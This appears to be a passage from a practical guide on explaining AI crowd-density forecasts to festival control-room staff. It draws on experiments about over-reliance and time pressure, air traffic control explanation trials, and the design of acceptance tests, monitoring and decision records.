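| Countdown, advice after an answer | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

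Time pressure significantly raised over-reliance on advice shown first, from 41% to 59%. Showing advice first saved 14 seconds per puzzle compared with showing it afterwards, with no significant loss of accuracy. Under pressure, people with either kind of advice did far better than people with none.

These results indicate the direction of the effects in control rooms, but not their size. The participants were not experts, and nobody's safety depended on their decisions. They also had everything they needed to check the advice on the screen, whereas a crowd manager at 20:00 can't yet check a forecast for 20:10.

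In a newer experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, repeated the task with an AI system's estimate beside each image. They judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted automation bias whenever an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing but the second was on the wrong side, as was the AI's.

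This happened in about 7% of the assisted judgements, 19 out of 280 both with and without the countdown. In those cases, though, the experts' average error rose from 19.4 percentage points without the countdown to 27.8 with it. Their reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted completely), rose from 0.48 to 0.54. More experienced experts relied on it less.

The AI reduced the experts' average error, but of the 67 judgements that followed it across the threshold, 29 became right and 38 became wrong. This is a concern for the quay, where which side of 5.0 a judgement falls on matters more than the average error. However, no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of those experts might have changed their minds anyway.

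Of the three experiments here, this one is the most similar to control-room work, because estimating a proportion by eye and comparing it with a threshold is much like judging crowd density from a camera. But the difference in error size is based on 19 cases in each condition, and a countdown on each image differs from the pressure of a crowd building up. Earlier research is also divided, and Rosbach and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on automation less when time was short.

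Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, varied the speed of the advice. Seventeen people in virtual reality watched the ground from a simulated drone and had about two and a half seconds to classify each object as a target or not. One assistant marked the object instantly and was right 78% of the time. The other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. When the assistant was wrong, people classified the object correctly 50.2% of the time with the instant assistant and 61.1% with the delayed one.

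Baker and colleagues conclude that the delay let people form their own view first. That is plausible, but they changed speed and reliability together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A one-second delay also has no obvious use in a crowd forecast that arrives minutes ahead.

Their result for groups is more relevant. The researchers combined individual answers into imaginary teams of eight, whose members never spoke to each other. When the assistant was wrong, these teams were right 74.1% of the time with the instant assistant and 100% with the delayed one. Adding people helps little if the same wrong cue has misled all of them. On the quay, a police officer who has read the same alert as the crowd manager cannot give an independent second opinion. The person checking the camera should give their own count before hearing the forecast. This takes no extra time because the procedure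 already includes the check.

### What air traffic projects concluded about timing

TAPAS, a European research project, built two tools for air traffic staff and studied when the staff needed explanations. One tool worked a day ahead, delaying flights or capping their altitude to relieve overloaded sectors. The other looked ten minutes ahead for aircraft that would come too close together and suggested instructions to separate them. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, describe three-day simulations of each tool with Spanish operational staff.

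The main conclusion of this research is that people need full explanations in training but few explanations during operations. Once staff understood how a tool worked, they rarely looked at the details again. During live work, they cared more about the effect of a proposed solution than the reasons for it. The controllers wanted to see one best solution by default, with others available on request. They also wanted the information on the radar screen, because looking at a second screen took their eyes off the traffic.

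The day-ahead planners had far more time, but during operations they had no use for a step-by-step account of how the algorithm reached its answer. They wanted to see the effect on each sector, such as the delay saved, and to trace a measure down to individual flights. An hour to decide is therefore a reason to show more about the situation and the options, and only occasionally more about the algorithm.

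These are opinions gathered through questionnaires, observation and discussion. The ten-minute tool had no separate explanation component, so its users could only guess that more explanation wouldn't have helped. Valle and colleagues also found that trust grew mainly through continued use. A five-day festival is too short for that, so its crew has an even greater need for the explanations during training.

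Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, turn the same idea into a design method. Construal level theory, which is easy to confuse with cognitive load theory because they share initials, holds that people think about distant events in general terms and about near ones in detail. The method has five steps:

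1. Study the operators' tasks and find the moments when they need information.
2. Decide which information matters for each decision.
3. Arrange it in levels, from a summary to the full data.
4. Set a reading time for each level.
5. Try the levels on operators and remove any they don't need.

Researchers applied a four-level explanation scheme to an assistant that suggests the order of take-offs and landings at Alicante airport. The first level is an overview of traffic that a controller should absorb in under five seconds. The second adds the suggested change and its main reason, and should take under ten seconds to read. Clicking on an aircraft's number opens the third, which shows the data behind the change and should take less than a minute. The fourth is a log of all changes, which should take one to five minutes to read after the shift. The short explanations always begin with the same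 phrase, "Expected time to use the runway", so that controllers know where to look.

The design has less support from the theory than its name suggests. The theory predicts that people think about an imminent event in detail, whereas the interface shows the least detail when the decision is most urgent. The reading times are also targets rather than measurements, and the early trials used simple prototypes. But setting a reading time for each piece of text is good practice whatever the theory, and an event team can test those times with a stopwatch.

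### Seconds, minutes or an hour

Britain's National Fire Chiefs Council already recognises that the time available changes how people decide. Its *Decision-making*, written for control rooms, notes that staff must send the first crews quickly, often with limited information, but can take longer over relief crews. In companion guidance for commanders at the scene, the council adds that the first to arrive at a threat to life will probably decide intuitively, while a senior commander planning a large operation may work analytically.

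An event team can apply the same distinction to explanations. For each decision, it should work out how much time is available, subtract the time needed for checks and phone calls, and choose a form of explanation that fits in the time left.

| Time left | What the operator sees | When the operator learns the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A trigger and one rehearsed action | Before the event |
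| Minutes | One line of cause, certainty and consequence, with a "Why?" button | With the alert |
| An hour or more | The full breakdown, starting with a summary | While planning |

**Seconds.** Suppose nobody acts on the forecast at 20:00 and the quay keeps filling. The safety plan needs a last trigger that requires no discussion. Closure takes six minutes to have its full effect. If 250 people arrive and 60 leave each minute, another 1,140 will join the crowd in that time, so the order has to go out before the quay holds 3,860. The team could round this down and print a card:

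When time is short, an explanation might read, "There are 3,800 people on the quay and the number is rising, so close the gate unless people on the approach can't move back. We expect the count to stop rising within six minutes."

The organiser, the police and the medical team agree the reasoning in advance, which also saves the three minutes they would need to agree the closure by phone. The exception covers cases where closing the gate would move the danger outside it. The last sentence gives the crowd manager a way to tell whether people are getting in some other way, which they are if the count is still rising after six minutes.

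Rehearsal matters as much as the wording. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American emergency medical workers, who described falling back on their training under stress. The paper cites a simulated heart emergency in which stressed paramedics still performed well-practised checklist actions, but their communication and their memory of the case got worse. A crew is unlikely to act as reliably on a trigger it has only read about. The team also has to recalculate the trigger if the conditions it is based on change, for example if a new food stall narrows the exit.

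The forecast at 20:00 leaves about four minutes for reading and deciding, which is enough time for a one-line explanation. The "Why?" button, which one of the air traffic controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues suggested, can open a short list covering the ferry, the slow exit, the range of the forecast and anything the model leaves out. A warning about a stopped counter still has to appear automatically.

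At 19:00 the team might have an hour or more to decide whether to bring in extra stewards or ask the ferry company to use another landing. That is enough time to review each input's contribution to the forecast, the forecast under each option, the model's record on busy evenings and the events missing from its data. The summary should still come first, with the details below for anyone who doubts it.

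### Writing the quay alert

Here is a poor alert for the quay at 20:00:

"High crowd density is predicted on the quay, reaching 4.4 people/m² at 20:10 (84% confidence). Ferry arrivals (+0.9), current density (+0.8) and exit rate (+0.5) contribute to this prediction. Please monitor the quay and take appropriate action."

Most of this is accurate, but it could easily lead the crowd manager to keep the gate open. The density looks reassuring because it is below the limit of 5.0. The 84% is the chance that the quay stays *below* 5.0 at 20:10, but a hurried reader could take it as the chance of danger or as a score for the model. The drivers have the names that programmers gave them. "Monitor" suggests waiting, and "appropriate action" leaves the crowd manager to work out what to do, although the safety plan already specifies it.

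A better alert reads:

When time is short, an explanation can be as brief as this message: "Close the Quay gate now and divert people at the junction. After 20:08 it will be too late. A ferry is in and the exit is slow. If the gate stays open, there is a 57% chance of passing 5.0 by 20:15. The plan is to close the gate when that chance reaches 5%."

| Words | What they do |
|---|---|
| Quay | Tell the crowd manager which camera to look at |
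| close gate now | Give the action first, in case nobody reads further |
| divert at junction | Prevent the closure from filling the approach |
| Too late after 20:08 | Give the deadline as a clock time, so nobody has to subtract |
| Ferry in, exit slow | Give the cause in terms that staff can check on camera or by radio |
| If gate stays open | State the action that the forecast assumes |
| 57% chance of passing 5.0 | Give the certainty and the consequence together |
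| by 20:15 | Look far enough ahead to include the danger |
| plan: close at 5% | Show that the chance is far above the agreed threshold |

The 57% figure assumes that the 20:15 forecast (5.1 with the gate open) has the same standard error, 0.6, as the 20:10 forecast. At about four words a second, the alert takes roughly eight seconds to read, which is within the ten-second target for the second level at Alicante.

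The word "now" is included because people given only a deadline may wait until just before it. After 20:08, closing the gate is no longer expected to keep the quay below 5.0, and an order given at 20:08 would have about an even chance of failing. "Close gate by 20:08" would therefore wrongly suggest that an order at 20:07 is safe.

The alert should always use the same order, with the action first and the probability last. If the gate counter stops, the fallback should replace the probability: "Quay: gate counter stopped at 19:58. Send steward to count."

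### Does making operators think cost lives?

Designers who want to reduce over-reliance often make people answer before they see the advice, or confirm that they have considered it. These steps take time, and a delay can be fatal when a quay is filling with people. Results from the logic puzzles partly support this concern. Under time pressure, answering first took 14 seconds longer and cut over-reliance from 59% to 44%, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy.

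How much 14 seconds matters depends on when they come. With the same standard error of 0.6, the chance of passing 5.0 at the peak rises with each minute of delay:

| Order to close given at | Peak density forecast | Chance of passing 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 3.8 | 3% |
| 20:02 | 4.1 | 7% |
| 20:04 | 4.4 | 16% |
| 20:06 | 4.7 | 30% |
| 20:08 | 5.0 | 47% |

A 14-second pause adds less than half a percentage point at 20:00 and about two percentage points just before 20:08. A brief check therefore does little harm when an alert first appears but increasingly more harm later, and there should be no pause once the last trigger has gone off.

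Thinking through a decision need not take longer if people have practised it. Cohen-Hatton and Honey gave British fire commanders about an hour's training before a set of virtual emergencies. One group learned to ask themselves three quick questions before acting: what they were trying to achieve, what they expected to happen, and whether the benefits justified the risks. A comparison group received standard training. In all, 46 commanders finished.

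Those who had learned the questions usually made a plan before acting, while the others usually acted straight away. They also anticipated what would happen next more than twice as often as the others. They responded to unexpected events in 4.45 seconds on average, compared with 5.73 for the others. The difference was not significant, but the figures make a slowdown of more than about two seconds unlikely. The study did not test whether the plans were better or whether the whole incident took longer. NFCC's guidance now includes a similar check between planning and action.

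This evidence favours training people to ask the questions over building a compulsory pause into the software. A pause also guards mainly against needless closures. It does not help with the more dangerous error, a forecast that is too low, because no alert appears.

The best time to make a crowd manager think is therefore before an alert. For example, the manager could estimate the density from the cameras every 15 minutes, write it down and only then look at the system's figure for the same moment. None of these experiments tested such a routine, but it wouldn't take up time during an emergency. It would also give the manager a chance to notice a stopped gate counter that the software had missed.

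## Testing explanations with operators

An alert can follow all this advice on wording and timing without improving the crowd manager's decisions. To find out whether it helps, testers have to show operators the screen, include some wrong forecasts, and record what the operators do. Most trials with professionals have involved air traffic controllers and have mainly measured what the controllers liked.

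### ARTIMATION: a bare solution, a heat map and a storyboard

ARTIMATION, an EU-funded project, tested ways of explaining a program that keeps aircraft apart. The program, a genetic algorithm, generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best ones, alters and combines them, and repeats the process. It rates a set higher if it has shorter conflicts, shorter routes and fewer instructions for the controller to give.

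Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, report the main trial, held at a French training school with 21 people. The abstract counts 10 experts and 11 students, but the methods section describes 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to start work. The participants compared three displays:

| Display | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Bare solution | The new flight paths, the instructions in order, and the smallest distance between aircraft |
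| Heat map | The same, plus green and red areas for the safe and unsafe paths the program had explored |
| Storyboard | The solution step by step, sometimes a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller delayed |

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of simulated traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. They saw three conflicts with each display, and the first was for practice.

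All 11 experts preferred the bare solution, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it as the tool they would like to use, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Across both groups, people understood the bare solution better than the storyboard (p = 0.030), and their trust did not differ significantly between displays.

In interviews, controllers said that the heat map hid parts of the radar picture and that the storyboard took too long to read. They thought both would be more useful in training. Some participants, most often students, said that a proposal unlike their own made them doubt themselves. Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a decision has to be made very quickly.

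The trial gives only limited support for that advice. The paper doesn't score the solutions that participants drew, so it can't show which display led to safer ones. Its "task performance" results are the participants' own opinions. Nearly every average score in its tables is a whole number of ninths, which 21 people would be unlikely to produce, so the tables may come from the project's earlier trial with nine controllers. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) describe that trial in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*.

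The participants also wore headsets that recorded their brain activity. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) compared the bare solution with the heat map in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, apparently in the same 21 people. They estimated mental workload from two brain rhythms, one that strengthens with effort and one that weakens. Workload was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), and the effect was similar for experts and students. Students expected the tool to improve their work more than experts did, but the heat map did not significantly change these expectations.

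Lower workload could mean that the heat map made the solution easier to grasp, or that people thought about it less. Determining which is true would require data on their decisions, but Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they had none on speed, accuracy or errors.

The two papers also contradict each other. Cartocci and colleagues report that people were more willing to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048), whereas Hurter and colleagues found that people preferred the bare solution (p = 0.033). Both results combine answers to the same two statements, about wanting to use the tool in future and liking the interface. Cartocci and colleagues don't reconcile the results, and they write in their summary of the interviews that the experts favoured the bare solution. The questionnaire is therefore weak evidence for either display.

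ARTIMATION's other trial concerned forecasts of take-off delays. Fennedy and colleagues summarise it in their review of earlier work. Controllers saw the output of three attribution methods, SHAP, LIME and DALEX, as charts with red bars for factors that lengthened the delay and green bars for those that shortened it. They preferred DALEX, but criticised all three for not showing why the chosen factors mattered operationally. The problem lay in the choice of factors, so a better chart would not have solved it.

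### MAHALO: advice that resembles the controller's own

MAHALO, another EU-funded project, investigated whether advice should resemble what the controller would have done, come with an explanation, or both. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden for *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* and analysed the data from 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that recommended turning one of two aircraft.

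The advice followed the controller's own style, the group's style, or an optimal solution that ignored their preferences. It had one of three levels of detail: a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a written explanation. Each controller completed all nine combinations in two different conflicts, making 18 runs.

*Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a project summary on CORDIS, reports that the style of the advice affected how often controllers accepted it and how much they agreed with it, while the amount of detail had no strong effect. Controllers sometimes responded better to the group's style or the optimal solution than to advice that resembled their own style. Those whose preferred spacing between aircraft was close to that of the optimal solution viewed it more favourably, and their view held steady or improved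 as the detail increased. Explanations may therefore work best on people who already agree with the advice, which is of little use for catching mistakes.

A project paper, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, sums up the idea in a grid, which labels advice that matches the controller's style and explains itself "Perfect AI". The controller sees this AI as doing the right thing for reasons they understand. However, advice can match someone's style and still be wrong. If a crowd manager habitually closes the gate too late, a system that learned this habit would match the manager's style perfectly and be dangerous.

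CORDIS makes a similar point in a thought experiment. A good explanation should make controllers *less* willing to accept poor advice. MAHALO had no condition with deliberately bad advice, so it couldn't test this.

### Retired police officers and a system that was wrong half the time

A study of policing did include bad advice, with the AI system wrong in four of eight rounds. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch police officers to decide which of several places on a map to patrol. The title quotes a participant. In each round, an officer had three minutes to read investigation notes, choose a place, see the system's choice and make a final decision. The system's choice came with no explanation or with one in text, pictures or both.

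Officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 41 for the others, but they did not make better decisions. On average, officers chose correctly in four of the eight rounds. They would also have got four right by always following the system, and five by always following the notes.

With 12 officers and four versions, the trust result depends on about three people in the key group. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 180 members of the public, 45 for each version. They found explanations with pictures more useful than no explanation, but the type of explanation affected neither the participants' trust nor how well they told good advice from bad. Twelve participants said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they did what the system suggested.

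The crimes were imaginary, so the researchers had to decide which places counted as correct. The explanations may also have contained too little information for operators to spot the errors. Even so, the study gives good reason not to accept a system just because operators say they trust it.

### Were the explanations unnecessary, bad or badly tested?

These trials offer some evidence that professionals don't need explanations during live work. The experts in ARTIMATION unanimously preferred the "bare" solution, and staff in the TAPAS simulations rarely looked at the details once they knew the tools. However, the "bare" solution included the smallest distance between the aircraft, which answers the safety question that the controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues ranked first. The experts may have rejected an account of the algorithm's search because they already had the consequence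 they cared about. Most of them also considered the solutions good, and people need reasons least when the advice is right.

Alternatively, these particular explanations may have been bad. The heat map covered the radar, the storyboard was slow, and the delay charts listed factors that meant little to controllers. This is convincing for ARTIMATION but less so for MAHALO, which added a diagram and a short text to a realistic radar display and still found no strong effect. Because it is too easy to blame every failure on the design, anyone who believes that better explanations would help should be able to name one in advance and show that it works better than the screen without explanations.

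The trials may also have been too small. With 21 people who each see both displays, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about two-thirds of its standard deviation across people. The trust result among the police officers compares about three people with nine, so the difference there would have to be about two standard deviations. But sample size can't be the only reason, because the experiment with 180 members of the public was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect on the quality of reliance and found none.

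The most serious weakness of the ARTIMATION and MAHALO trials is that they mainly recorded preferences, agreement and acceptance, and neither deliberately included wrong advice. Their results justify keeping a live screen simple, but they don't show whether a festival's explanation helps a crowd manager notice a bad forecast, so the festival has to test that itself.

### Designing an acceptance test

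The test should compare two screens that both show the forecast, the deadline for closing the gate and any sensor warnings. Only one should also show the explanation. If the other screen lacked the deadline, testers would credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the deadline.

Operators work through simulated evenings with camera images, radio messages and a running clock. A simulator has to supply the outcome both with the gate open and with it closed. The supplier then makes some forecasts wrong, as in these examples:

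| What goes wrong | Forecast for 20:15 with the gate open | Density that follows | Clue available to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counter freezes and the software misses it | 2.1 | 5.1 | The camera shows people still walking in |
| A second ferry arrives | 3.6 | 5.3 | A radio message says it is docking |
| A ferry turns back | 5.2 | 3.7 | A radio message says so |
| Stewards open another exit | 5.1 | 3.8 | The camera shows people leaving faster |

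Every wrong forecast in the test needs a clue that lets the operator detect the error, or the test will only measure luck. The errors should also be large enough that the right action is indisputable. An explanation can help by naming something the operator can check. If it gives "ferry due at 20:05" as the cause and the crowd manager hears on the radio that the ferry has turned back, the manager knows that the forecast is too high. The supplier's real software must generate these explanations from the faulty inputs, because a person who knows the answer would be tempted to add a hint.

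The test must also use real time limits, and it should include the camera check and the call to the police. A late decision counts as leaving the gate open. ARTIMATION's participants, by contrast, had up to a minute to study a single conflict, with no other traffic to manage.

Four results matter:

- **Decision quality:** how often the operator takes the right action, with each mistake weighted by its cost in the safety plan.
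- **Response time:** the time from the alert to the order, including the slowest tenth of decisions and any that miss the deadline.
- **Over-reliance:** the share of wrong forecasts that the operator follows.
- **Wrongful rejection:** the share of correct forecasts that the operator overrules.

Over-reliance and wrongful rejection each mix a dangerous mistake with a cheaper one, so the team should also count them by direction:

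| | Operator follows the forecast | Operator overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of danger, correct | Right | Gate left open in danger |
| Forecast of danger, wrong | Needless closure | Right |
| Forecast of safety, correct | Right | Needless closure |
| Forecast of safety, wrong | Gate left open in danger | Right |

Measuring only how often people agree with the system can hide all of this. In the police study, someone who got every round right would have agreed with the system half the time, as would someone who followed it only when it was wrong.

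Some researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, so that they can count how often people change their minds. An acceptance test shouldn't include this step unless operators also do it in the control room. In Swaroop and colleagues' study using logic puzzles, answering first reduced over-reliance under time pressure, so adding the step only to the test could make a screen look safer than it would be in use.

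### How many operators the test needs

Suppose operators follow 50% of wrong forecasts on the bare screen, and the team hopes that the explanation will cut this to 35%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of independent decisions needed for each screen is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

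where *p*₁ is 0.50 and *p*₂ is 0.35. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 7.85 × 0.4775 / 0.0225, or about 167. Only decisions on wrong forecasts count towards the total, since an operator can't over-rely on a correct one.

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If each operator makes *m* decisions and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the total must be larger by a factor of

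1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If each operator makes ten decisions and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each screen then needs about 317 decisions, which takes 32 operators, or 64 in total if each operator sees only one screen.

The test needs far fewer people if everyone uses both screens. Some operators are more trusting than others whichever screen they use, and comparing each person's decisions on the two screens removes much of that variation. If one person's decisions are as correlated across screens as within a screen, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1 − *ρ*, or 0.9.

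| Design | Operators in total | Wrong forecasts per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator sees one screen | 64 | 10 |
| Each sees both, 5 wrong forecasts on each | 30 | 10 |
| Each sees both, 10 wrong forecasts on each | 15 | 20 |
| The same, but the correlation across screens is only 0.05 | 24 | 20 |

The last row applies when the explanation helps some people much more than others. Teams using both screens should add about two operators because these formulas slightly underestimate the number needed for small groups.

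Operators can apply what they learn from one screen to the other. Someone who has seen explanations about frozen counters may start checking the counters on the screen without explanations too, which hides part of the explanations' benefit. Half the operators should therefore start with each screen, and each simulated evening should appear equally often with both. As a rough check, the team can compare the two groups on their first screen alone, before they have seen the other one.

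Few festivals have 15 crowd managers, so several events that use the same software could share a test, or borrow station supervisors with similar duties. A test with six operators would reliably detect only a very large improvement, from 50% to roughly 20%. The team can still learn a lot from watching them, but it shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as proof that the explanation is harmless or useless.

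### Why one session isn't enough

As operators get used to a system, some start to follow it without checking, others tire of false alarms and ignore it, and others learn when it tends to be wrong. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 of the trials took repeated exposure into account.

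The paper separates four effects, which all compare groups at the same point in time. Suppose that, on the fifth evening, operators who have never had the explanation decide correctly 60% of the time. Three other groups do the same task:

| Group on the fifth evening | Correct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the explanation for the first time | 72% | Immediate effect: +12 points (72 − 60) |
| Has had it every evening | 64% | Habituation effect: −8 points (64 − 72) |
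| The same group, compared with those who never had it | 64% | Global effect: +4 points (64 − 60) |
| Had it for four evenings, then lost it | 55% | Skilling effect: −5 points (55 − 60) |

A team that ran only one session would see the 12-point gain but not the eight-point loss. It would also miss that operators had become worse at working without the explanation, which matters when the software fails. An unfamiliar explanation may instead slow people down at first and help them later, in which case a team that ran only one session would reject a good design.

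Switching screens at random from one decision to the next doesn't solve the problem, because operators still get help less often in the trial than they would in service. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become more likely to follow an algorithm the more often it has helped them before. If constant use would eventually raise that likelihood by 20 percentage points, a trial that gives help in only half the decisions will raise it by about 10.

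The paper proposes a design in which some people always have help, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. This design measures all four effects but needs many participants. In one set of simulations where over-reliance grew over time, it needed at least 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than random switching when habits formed strongly, and about 3,700 when they formed weakly.

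An event team can use a simpler plan in which each operator attends four sessions of ten simulated evenings, with five wrong forecasts per session. Operators use one screen for the first two sessions and the other for the last two, which gives the ten wrong forecasts per screen in the table above. Comparing the two sessions on each screen gives an early sign of habits forming. Starting each evening four to five minutes before the deadline keeps each session under an hour. At the full 8.3 minutes per evening, the 40 evenings would take more than five hours.

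Forecasts that are wrong half the time will make operators suspicious, so over-reliance will probably be lower in the test than in real use, though the comparison between screens is still fair. A fifth session, some weeks into the season, should therefore contain 20 correct forecasts followed by a single wrong one. Afterwards, operators should work a few evenings without forecasts, to check whether they can still judge a crowd from the cameras.

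### Pass marks

The team should write down the pass marks before the test, or it will be tempted to choose ones that the system has met. These are reasonable starting points for a test with 15 to 17 operators:

| Measure | Pass mark for the screen with the explanation |
|---|---|
| Over-reliance | At least 15 percentage points lower than on the bare screen, and the difference is statistically significant |
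| Wrongful rejection | The 95% upper limit for any increase is below 10 points |
| Response time | Median no more than 15 seconds longer, and no more missed deadlines |
| Decision quality | Lower total cost of mistakes, at the error rate expected in service |
| Habituation | Over-reliance no more than 10 points higher in the second session than in the first |
| Trust | No pass mark, but ratings should be lower after wrong forecasts than after correct ones |

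A limit of 5 percentage points for wrongful rejection would be safer, but confirming it would take about 445 independent decisions per screen if the usual rate is 10%. The test has only about 150 correct forecasts per screen, which is enough for a limit of 10 points. Habituation is even harder to measure, because each session has only five wrong forecasts per operator. A result over that limit is a reason to run another session before rejecting the screen.

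The mark for decision quality guards against an explanation that makes operators doubt correct forecasts as well as wrong ones. Suppose an explanation cuts the share of wrong forecasts that operators accept from 50% to 34%, but raises the share of correct forecasts they reject from 10% to 22%. In the test, where half the forecasts are wrong, mistakes fall from 30% to 28% of decisions. In service, where perhaps one forecast in ten is wrong, they would rise from 14% to about 23%. The team should then weight the two kinds of mistake by their consequences in the safety plan.

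Small tests of a single feature need the same caution. If an operator team states the closing deadline correctly in 18 of 20 rehearsals, its observed success rate is 90%, but its true rate could be as low as 68%. A test of this size is acceptable for a first check of the wording, but it does not prove 90% reliability.

If the explanation fails the test, the organiser can still use the screen without it, with the deadline and sensor warnings in place. The explanation may be worth keeping for training, where the controllers in the ARTIMATION project thought explanations would help most.

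### Signs of failure after launch

Live use will produce too few wrong forecasts to measure over-reliance directly. If a festival has two clearly wrong forecasts a year, collecting 167 would take more than 80 years. The team therefore has to watch for earlier signs of over-reliance and repeat part of the test each season.

| Sign | What it may mean | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Operators acknowledge alerts faster than they can read them | They have stopped reading | More than one in ten within three seconds, for an alert that takes eight to read |
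| Camera checks become rarer while alerts stay as frequent | Growing over-reliance | Checks follow fewer than nine in ten alerts |
| Operators overrule or ignore more alerts | Alert fatigue, or a worse model | The rate doubles compared with the first month |
| Density estimates made before looking at the screen get worse | Loss of skill | The average error grows by a quarter |
| Operators follow more wrong forecasts in a drill | Growing over-reliance | 10 points above the acceptance test |

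The limits are again starting points. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation. For example, operators may be checking the cameras less often because a colleague now does it for them. Crossing a limit should therefore lead to a conversation with the operators before anyone changes the screen.

Operators should do drills with wrong forecasts only in a simulator. Putting a false forecast on a live screen could cause the kind of accident the system is meant to prevent, and operators who knew about the practice might treat a real warning as another test.

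The team should repeat the acceptance test whenever the supplier replaces the model, changes the explanation or adds an important input. Even a more accurate model needs testing, because operators who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one and may become more likely to over-rely on the forecasts.

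## Recording and justifying the decision

Someone will eventually ask the crowd manager why they closed the gate or left it open, perhaps a trader who lost an evening's takings or an investigator a year after people died. By then everyone will know how the evening ended, which the crowd manager didn't know when deciding at 20:00.

### What counts as an adequate justification

British police have a standard that suits decisions taken in minutes. Under the College of Policing's *National decision model*, officers should be able to say that a decision was proportionate, legitimate, necessary and ethical, and "reasonable in the circumstances facing them at the time". If it was, their supervisors should support them even when the decision turned out badly.

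The main reason for this standard is that outcomes depend partly on luck. If a crowd manager ignores the 57% warning at 20:00 without checking anything, nothing will go wrong on 43 such evenings in 100. A reviewer who looked only at outcomes would find no fault on those evenings, and might criticise a careful colleague who closed the gate and annoyed the traders.

A decision has to be judged on what the person knew at the time, including what they could easily have found out. Under the police model, officers ask themselves what they don't know and how much time they have. Checking a camera takes a minute, so a crowd manager who had eight minutes can't plead ignorance of what it showed, but one who had thirty seconds fairly could.

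Reviewers can compare the written record with camera footage, radio recordings and the software's timestamps. If they relied on the record alone, people could excuse a disaster with tidy paperwork. The standard also protects only the person who made the decision. If a frozen counter led to a bad forecast, the crowd manager may have acted reasonably, but the organiser still has to answer for buying the software.

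An adequate justification states what the operator knew, what information was missing, what they expected to happen if they acted or waited, and why the benefits of acting outweighed its drawbacks. A statement that the forecast was high gives only part of this information.

### A forecast in the Joint Decision Model

Police, fire and ambulance services in the UK share a version of the police model for incidents they handle together. The *Joint Doctrine* (2024) of JESIP, the programme that coordinates the three services, sets out this Joint Decision Model as a loop of five steps around the single aim of saving lives and reducing harm.

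| Step | What the services do | What the forecast adds on the quay at 20:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information and intelligence | Share what each of them knows | A forecast of 5.1 for 20:15, alongside camera images and radio messages |
| Assess threats and risks, and develop a working strategy | Agree how likely and how serious the harm is, and what they want to achieve | The 57% chance, its causes (a ferry and a slow exit) and anything the model leaves out |
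| Consider powers, policies and procedures | Check what the law and their plans allow | The threshold of 5% in the safety plan |
| Identify options and contingencies | Ask whether each option fits the strategy, is feasible and is acceptable | What-if forecasts for closing now, closing later and leaving the gate open |
| Take action and review what happened | Carry out the decision and feed the result back into the first step | New counts to compare with the forecast for the action taken |

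JESIP distinguishes information from intelligence, which is information that somebody has evaluated, assessed for risk and analysed. By that definition a forecast is only information when it reaches the screen, however much computing went into it. JESIP's *Supporting Decision Making* lists five things to assess in any incoming report, and they work well for a forecast:

- **Relevance:** does it cover the quay, with the gate open, for long enough ahead?
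- **Accuracy:** how well does its starting count match the crowd on camera?
- **Timeliness:** how old is the newest count?
- **Source reliability:** how well has the model done on busy evenings?
- **Credibility:** does other information support or contradict it?

An explanation helps most with credibility. "A ferry is in" gives the crowd manager something to look for.

Before acting, the services go through a set of "decision controls". They first ask why they are doing this, what they think will happen, and whether the benefit is proportional to the risk. The British fire commanders in Cohen-Hatton and Honey's experiment practised nearly the same three questions. The services then check that they agree on the situation, the main uncertainties and the terminology. At this point they could discover that the police took 5.0 for a local peak when it is an average. Finally, each person asks whether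 the joint decision fits their own professional judgement, which gives a police commander who doubts the forecast a formal opportunity to say so.

Working through all five steps and the controls may take too long when a decision must be made within 8.3 minutes. JESIP lets responders adapt its decision model when time is critical, and warns that failing to decide can itself lead to deaths. An event team can also do much of the third and fourth steps beforehand by writing the threshold and the permitted actions into the safety plan.

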